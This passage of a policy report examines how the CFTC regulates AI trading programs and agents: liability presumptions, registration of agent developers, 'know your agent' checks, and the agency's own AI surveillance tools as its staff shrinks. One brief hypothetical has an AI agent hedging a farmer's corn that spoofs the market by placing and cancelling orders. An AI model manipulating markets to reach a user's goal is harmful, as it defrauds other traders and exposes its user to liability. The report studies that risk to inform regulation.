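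As Nelson describes it, the bill would have let the SEC impose triple penalties for violations that relied on deepfakes. It would also have presumed that whoever deployed the AI had the state of mind the offence required, unless the deployer had written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations. Goldsmith Romero called the triple penalties "treble damages", but damages normally go to victims, and Nelson describes fines.

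The presumption would have been the bigger change for the CFTC, whose fines can already reach triple the gain. At present, a firm takes some legal risk by studying its own program closely, because a report that the program seems to be spoofing is evidence of what the firm knew. A firm that doesn't look is safer, unless its ignorance is reckless. The presumption would give firms a reason to look, because a firm with no procedures for catching spoofing would be liable for it even if the CFTC found no incriminating email.

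Basing liability on whether a firm had reasonable procedures would be an imperfect fix. A firm with sensible written procedures could still escape liability for a program that did serious damage, and lawyers would no doubt soon sell a standard set of procedures. A small firm could be presumed guilty because of a defect in a model it had bought and couldn't inspect. Still, a court can more easily judge whether procedures were reasonable than determine what a program's owner intended it to do.

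Congress didn't pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025. The TAC's May 2024 recommendations didn't include powers like these.

### Agents that trade for their users

In May 2025 Johnson spoke at a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas symposium on the risks and opportunities of AI (Johnson, 2025, *Exploring AI Risks And Opportunities Across The Digital And Cyber Landscape*). She described a shift from generative AI to "agentic AI", which completes tasks, makes decisions and adapts in real time with less human direction. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Warns of Agentic AI Risks* lists uses she saw for it in finance, including continuous credit monitoring, automated auditing and fraud detection.

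AI agents extend the loophole from trading firms to ordinary customers. A farmer might tell an agent to protect the price of this year's corn as cheaply as it can, and the agent might find that it gets a better price by placing orders and cancelling them. The farmer, the developer and the broker could each plausibly blame someone else for the manipulation, because the farmer has never heard of spoofing, the developer sold a general-purpose assistant, and the broker only passed on the orders.

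The CEA makes people and companies liable for what their agents do within the scope of their employment. Congress wrote that clause with human agents in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it covers software and, if so, whose agent the software was. The farmer gave the instruction, but the developer may have far more control over how the software carries it out.

Michael Selig took up these questions on 28 October 2026 at the first Frontier Forum, one of a series of public roundtables that the CFTC (2026) had announced in September. The forum covered AI and agentic finance, in which AI agents hold assets or trade for a user without approval of each step. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) lists a session on which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent acts for someone in the market. "Super intelligence" in the title is the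 Trump administration's term for AI and doesn't imply ability beyond the human level. Most of the named speakers ran companies that build trading or computing products.

Selig's example was a refrigerator that stakes Ether and spends the rewards on groceries. Staking Ether, a cryptocurrency, means locking some of it up to help run its network in return for payment. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reported that Selig said the existing framework assumes regulators can identify each market participant and its role. A refrigerator that holds assets and trades does not clearly fit that framework.

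He asked whether the developer of such an agent has to register with the CFTC. People who are paid to advise others on derivatives generally have to register, but the agency exempts those who sell only standard advice, such as a newsletter, and don't manage customers' accounts. An agent that has information about a farmer's crop and places the orders looks more like a personal adviser than a newsletter. But the developer may have written it years earlier and may not know the farmer exists. If every such developer had to register, many small ones would probably give up. A blanket exemption, however, would let an adviser avoid registration by putting the same service into software.

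Selig also asked who is responsible for an agent's actions. Making the user liable is simple and would encourage people to be careful about what they delegate, but few customers could inspect an agent well enough to prevent spoofing. The developer is better placed to test for spoofing before release. The presumption in the Warner-Kennedy bill would be one way to divide the burden, since it would apply to whoever deployed the AI without taking reasonable precautions. The parties would still argue over whether the farmer or the developer had "deployed" it.

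He also asked how regulators could identify the customer behind an agent's trades. Brokers already run "know your customer" checks on people who open accounts, and a "know your agent" check would extend this to software. It might record who controls an agent, which model it runs on and what it has permission to do. If a thousand accounts started spoofing in the same way on the same morning, the CFTC could use these records to find out whether they all used one developer's agent, though that wouldn't settle who should pay the fine.

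According to EconoTimes, Selig also said agents could give smaller traders and businesses the kind of risk management that large institutions have. The corn farmer might get a hedge that is adjusted every day, which no human adviser would do for a crop worth $22,500. Selig also warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, that those built on similar models could trade alike, and that their speed could make surveillance and risk management harder. These concerns overlap heavily with those in the 2024 statements, despite the change of party and vocabulary.

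Law360 reported that Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance. He hasn't yet said what that means for the farmer, the developer or the broker. On 3 December, the CFTC proposed retail protections titled "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification". Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes them as a response to the growth in retail trading, and its summary doesn't mention AI agents. As of 5 December 2026, the CFTC does not appear to have proposed a rule on who must register an AI agent or who is liable for one.

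## The agency's own staff, data and AI tools

Any rule on trading programs or AI agents needs people to enforce it. To punish a firm whose program spoofs, the CFTC has to collect the order records, notice the pattern in them, investigate, and prove a violation in court. The TAC and Goldsmith Romero had already urged the agency to build its expertise. Behnam and Selig both promoted AI as a way to get more done with the staff they had. Selig had about 540 people when he made that argument to Congress, compared with about 700 under Behnam.

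### From trading data to a case

Ted Kaouk, the CFTC's chief data and AI officer, said in August 2024 that the agency takes in more than 15 billion records a day (FedScoop, *CFTC wants to transform enforcement work through AI and data ‘marathon’*). These records include swap transactions, prices, trading volumes and tips from the public.

The records are of limited use if every firm writes them differently. Behnam (2023), in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference*, recalled that the CFTC at first took a largely principles-based approach to swap reporting. Firms didn't settle on common standards, so the agency adopted more specific rules. It now requires, for example, a standard code for each company, which will help analysts connect a trader's swaps with its futures. This experience counts somewhat against Johnson's preference for broad principles,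 at least where the CFTC needs firms to report data that computers can compare.

In the summer of 2023, staff and contractors deployed a model that found previously undetected errors in exchanges' data. But such a model could also mistake an unusual but accurately reported burst of orders for a reporting error, and an analyst cleaning the data might then delete evidence of spoofing.

Spotting suspicious trades is harder. Behnam said the enforcement division's existing algorithms had already picked out several potential spoofing cases, some spanning more than one market, which had led to enforcement actions. He hoped AI would improve those algorithms. The following year, Kaouk's team was piloting AI to detect spoofing.

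False alarms could use up whatever time such a tool saves. Suppose a model checks 100,000 bursts of orders in a day, and 10 of them are spoofing. It catches 9 but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts, only 9 of them real. If each alert takes an hour to check, the agency needs about 126 people working eight-hour days. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 109 alerts, and 14 people could check them. Staff could also make the model less sensitive, but it would then miss more spoofing.

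Some frauds hardly appear in trading data. *Remarks Of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson At George Washington University* describes a South African company that claimed to trade Bitcoin with its own AI bot. The bot didn't exist and the company did very little trading, so a search for odd trades probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud. The CFTC won a $1.7 billion penalty, its largest ever.

The agency depends heavily on tips to uncover frauds like that. It has awarded whistleblowers about $390 million since 2014, in cases that brought nearly $3.2 billion in sanctions, according to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The inspector general also warns that the separate account for the whistleblower office's running costs expired in September 2025. If awards now empty the main fund, the office will have to close until more penalties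 come in.

Once staff have a lead, language models could help them search documents. Behnam wanted to use such software on the thousands of pages of PDFs and emails the agency receives each year, though he expected this to take several years. If a model invented a sentence in a summary, an investigator could pursue the wrong person. Staff would have to check each summary against the original before relying on it, which would reduce the time saved.

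An alert that nobody can explain is less of a problem if staff treat it only as a lead. Kaouk described the spoofing tool as a way to find patterns that "warrant further investigation". A lawyer can then prove the case from the orders and from what the trader wrote or said. The lawyer still has to find that evidence, question witnesses and persuade a judge, so better detection won't produce many more cases if the agency is short of lawyers.

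### Behnam's plan on a static budget

Behnam started with data and training. In 2023 he created the post of chief data scientist and hired a new chief data officer, Kaouk, who arrived in December. On 1 May 2024 he also made Kaouk the agency's first chief AI officer. The CFTC was moving its databases to Amazon's cloud, where it could rent computing power that a small agency could hardly afford to build. An agency-wide strategy for data and AI followed, meant to find the projects with the highest return. Behnam said it would "optimize the agency's limited resources".

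In his farewell speech, Behnam referred to a "largely static budget". Congress had given the CFTC $365 million for fiscal 2023 and the same amount for 2024, which was a cut after inflation. By January 2025, about 300 of the agency's roughly 700 employees had taken a course in data science, programming or cloud tools within the past year.

Kaouk (2024), in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10*, reported that the agency's central AI team, a new analytics section, had four staff plus contractors. The obstacles he listed were fairly basic. Staff needed training in Python and R, two common programming languages for data work, and the agency needed better access to standard AI software and better ways to put models into use. Behnam's "forward-looking AI culture" was still at an early stage when he left.

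The plan also promised that people would oversee the tools and that AI would inform decisions "rather than making them autonomously". Kaouk wrote the plan to comply with a Biden administration memo that the White House replaced in April 2025, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

### Johnson on resources and suptech

In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, Johnson (2024) called for more resources for several divisions so that they could supervise new technology for trading, clearing and settlement. She made this request alongside her proposal for an AI Fraud Task Force. She did not specify an amount of money or a number of staff, which made the request hard to budget for.

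By July 2025, when she spoke at George Washington University, Johnson was also arguing for supervisory technology, or suptech, which is software, including AI, that a regulator uses to watch markets and find violations. She said it could flag inconsistencies in the data firms submit and patterns that might indicate a violation. She cited a survey in which 47 of 50 financial supervisors had suptech projects under way. Those with a comprehensive strategy were much more likely to have put important tools to use. That doesn't show that the strategy was the cause, since a well-funded regulator can probably afford both.

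She also listed limits, including hallucinations (outputs a model makes up), inaccurate data and data leakage. Leakage would be especially damaging at the CFTC, which holds traders' confidential positions. Anyone who learned that a fund had to sell 5,000 corn contracts by Friday could sell first and profit from the fall in price. Kaouk's plan dealt with this risk by keeping data inside the agency's own networks when generative models processed it.

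### How many staff did the CFTC lose?

Press reports from 2026 put the CFTC's staff loss at 20% to 25%. The inspector general's count is the best starting point because it gives two payroll figures on the same basis. The payroll fell 21.5%, from about 708 at the end of fiscal 2024 to about 556 a year later. *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves*, published on 16 April 2026, put the number at that time at about 543, down 23% from the end of fiscal 2024.

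At a hearing that day, Representative Angie Craig gave the same decline as a round 20%. Coin Insider's *AI Helps CFTC Manage Crypto, Prediction Market Growth* puts it at about a quarter, which is a little high unless the figure is based on a different count.

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the CFTC asks for $410 million, $45 million more than in fiscal 2026, and 14 more staff for a total of 650, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). The implied starting point of 636 is presumably the number in the 2026 budget, because the agency had far fewer people at work.

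| Date | Full-time staff | Compared with September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | about 708 | |
| September 2025 | about 556 | down 21.5% |
| April 2026 | about 543 | down 23% |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 650 | down 8% |

To reach 650 from its April level, the CFTC would have to hire 107 people, not 14.

Digital Today reported that the enforcement division's staff would fall to 108 from 140 in 2025, while Coin Insider reported that the request would add three people. Both can be right if the division had already shrunk to about 105. Digital Today also reported that the number of enforcement lawyers in Chicago, home of the largest US futures exchange, had fallen from 20 to zero.

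Meanwhile, FIA's *The facts speak* (2026), by a former head of the CFTC, reports that the number of listed contracts rose 167% between 2024 and April 2026. With 23% fewer staff, the agency had about three and a half times as many contracts per employee. This ratio overstates the extra work, since a small prediction market on an award show needs less oversight than a crude oil contract. But the number of exchanges rose 53% in two years, to 23, and another 13 applications were pending.

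### Selig's case for a smaller agency

CFTC Chairman Michael Selig told the House Agriculture Committee on 16 April 2026 that he was upgrading the agency's surveillance tools (*Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig*). His prepared text doesn't mention AI, but the subject came up when members questioned him about staff.

Craig, the committee's senior Democrat, said the workforce was "stretched too thin", according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Chairman Says AI Helps Agency Run More Like a Business*. Selig replied that the agency was "running more efficiently and effectively than ever before" and credited the smaller government and new tools, including AI. When Representative Shontel Brown raised reports that the CFTC lacked resources, he called them "fake news" (FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*). He also said the agency would be "adequately staffed"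 under its budget proposal, but that proposal is for 650 people, so his statement doesn't show that 543 were enough.

Representative April McClain Delaney asked how the agency used AI and whether people were properly overseeing it. Selig talked mainly about Microsoft 365 products. He said the CFTC was training all its staff to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and that he expected it to make their daily work more productive. He also said other AI tools could help staff spot things faster in surveillance. At the time, the CFTC's public inventory listed only three uses of AI, and the agency was seeking $11 million more for its Division of Data.

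Selig was more specific about registration. *CFTC turns to AI for crypto registration applications* (The Block, 28 April 2026) reported that he told CoinDesk AI could review crypto firms' applications, flag problems for staff, and reject incomplete ones or "put them at the back of the line". Checking for missing pages is a sensible place to start because a person can quickly verify the result, though ordinary software can do it too. AI would be more useful for finding what Selig called "inadequate descriptions", but that takes judgement. A small firm with an unusual product could lose months because a model wrongly flagged its description. If no employee reviewed the rejection, the AI would be making the decision, which Kaouk had promised to avoid in the 2024 plan.

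The CFTC has also used AI to review public comments on prediction markets, according to Digital Today. In October, Selig told an audience in Washington about the agency's own use of AI. The Law360 headline *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* suggests that at least some of the policing tools were still being built. He had already cited such tools in April as one reason a smaller staff could cope.

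Selig's argument has some merit. The models he can buy are far more capable than those of 2023, and if they cut false alarms as sharply as in the example above, a small team could do what once took a large one. Behnam made much the same claim about productivity, but he was adding tools to a stable workforce, so the agency could carry on as before if a pilot failed. If Selig's tools don't work well enough, the CFTC will have to replace experienced people, which takes a long time. Some of the 300 employees trained under Behnam have probably left.

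Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* quotes a lawyer who once worked in enforcement at the exchange operator CME Group as saying that the losses in "headcount and expertise" had put the agency in "kind of a tough spot". Expertise is harder to replace with AI than headcount, because someone has to recognise when the model is wrong. In December 2025, the inspector general found that the chief risk officer had left in March 2023 and that only one employee was responsible for overseeing risk management across the agency. But the same office judged the CFTC's information security effective, which is some reassurance about leaks.

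Neither chair backed his claims with an error rate or a count of hours saved. The Block asked the agency whether its enforcement division used AI and what the risks were, but got no immediate reply. The CFTC could answer much of the criticism without revealing its methods to manipulators by publishing the share of AI alerts that led staff to open an investigation and the number of schemes that whistleblowers reported but its software missed.
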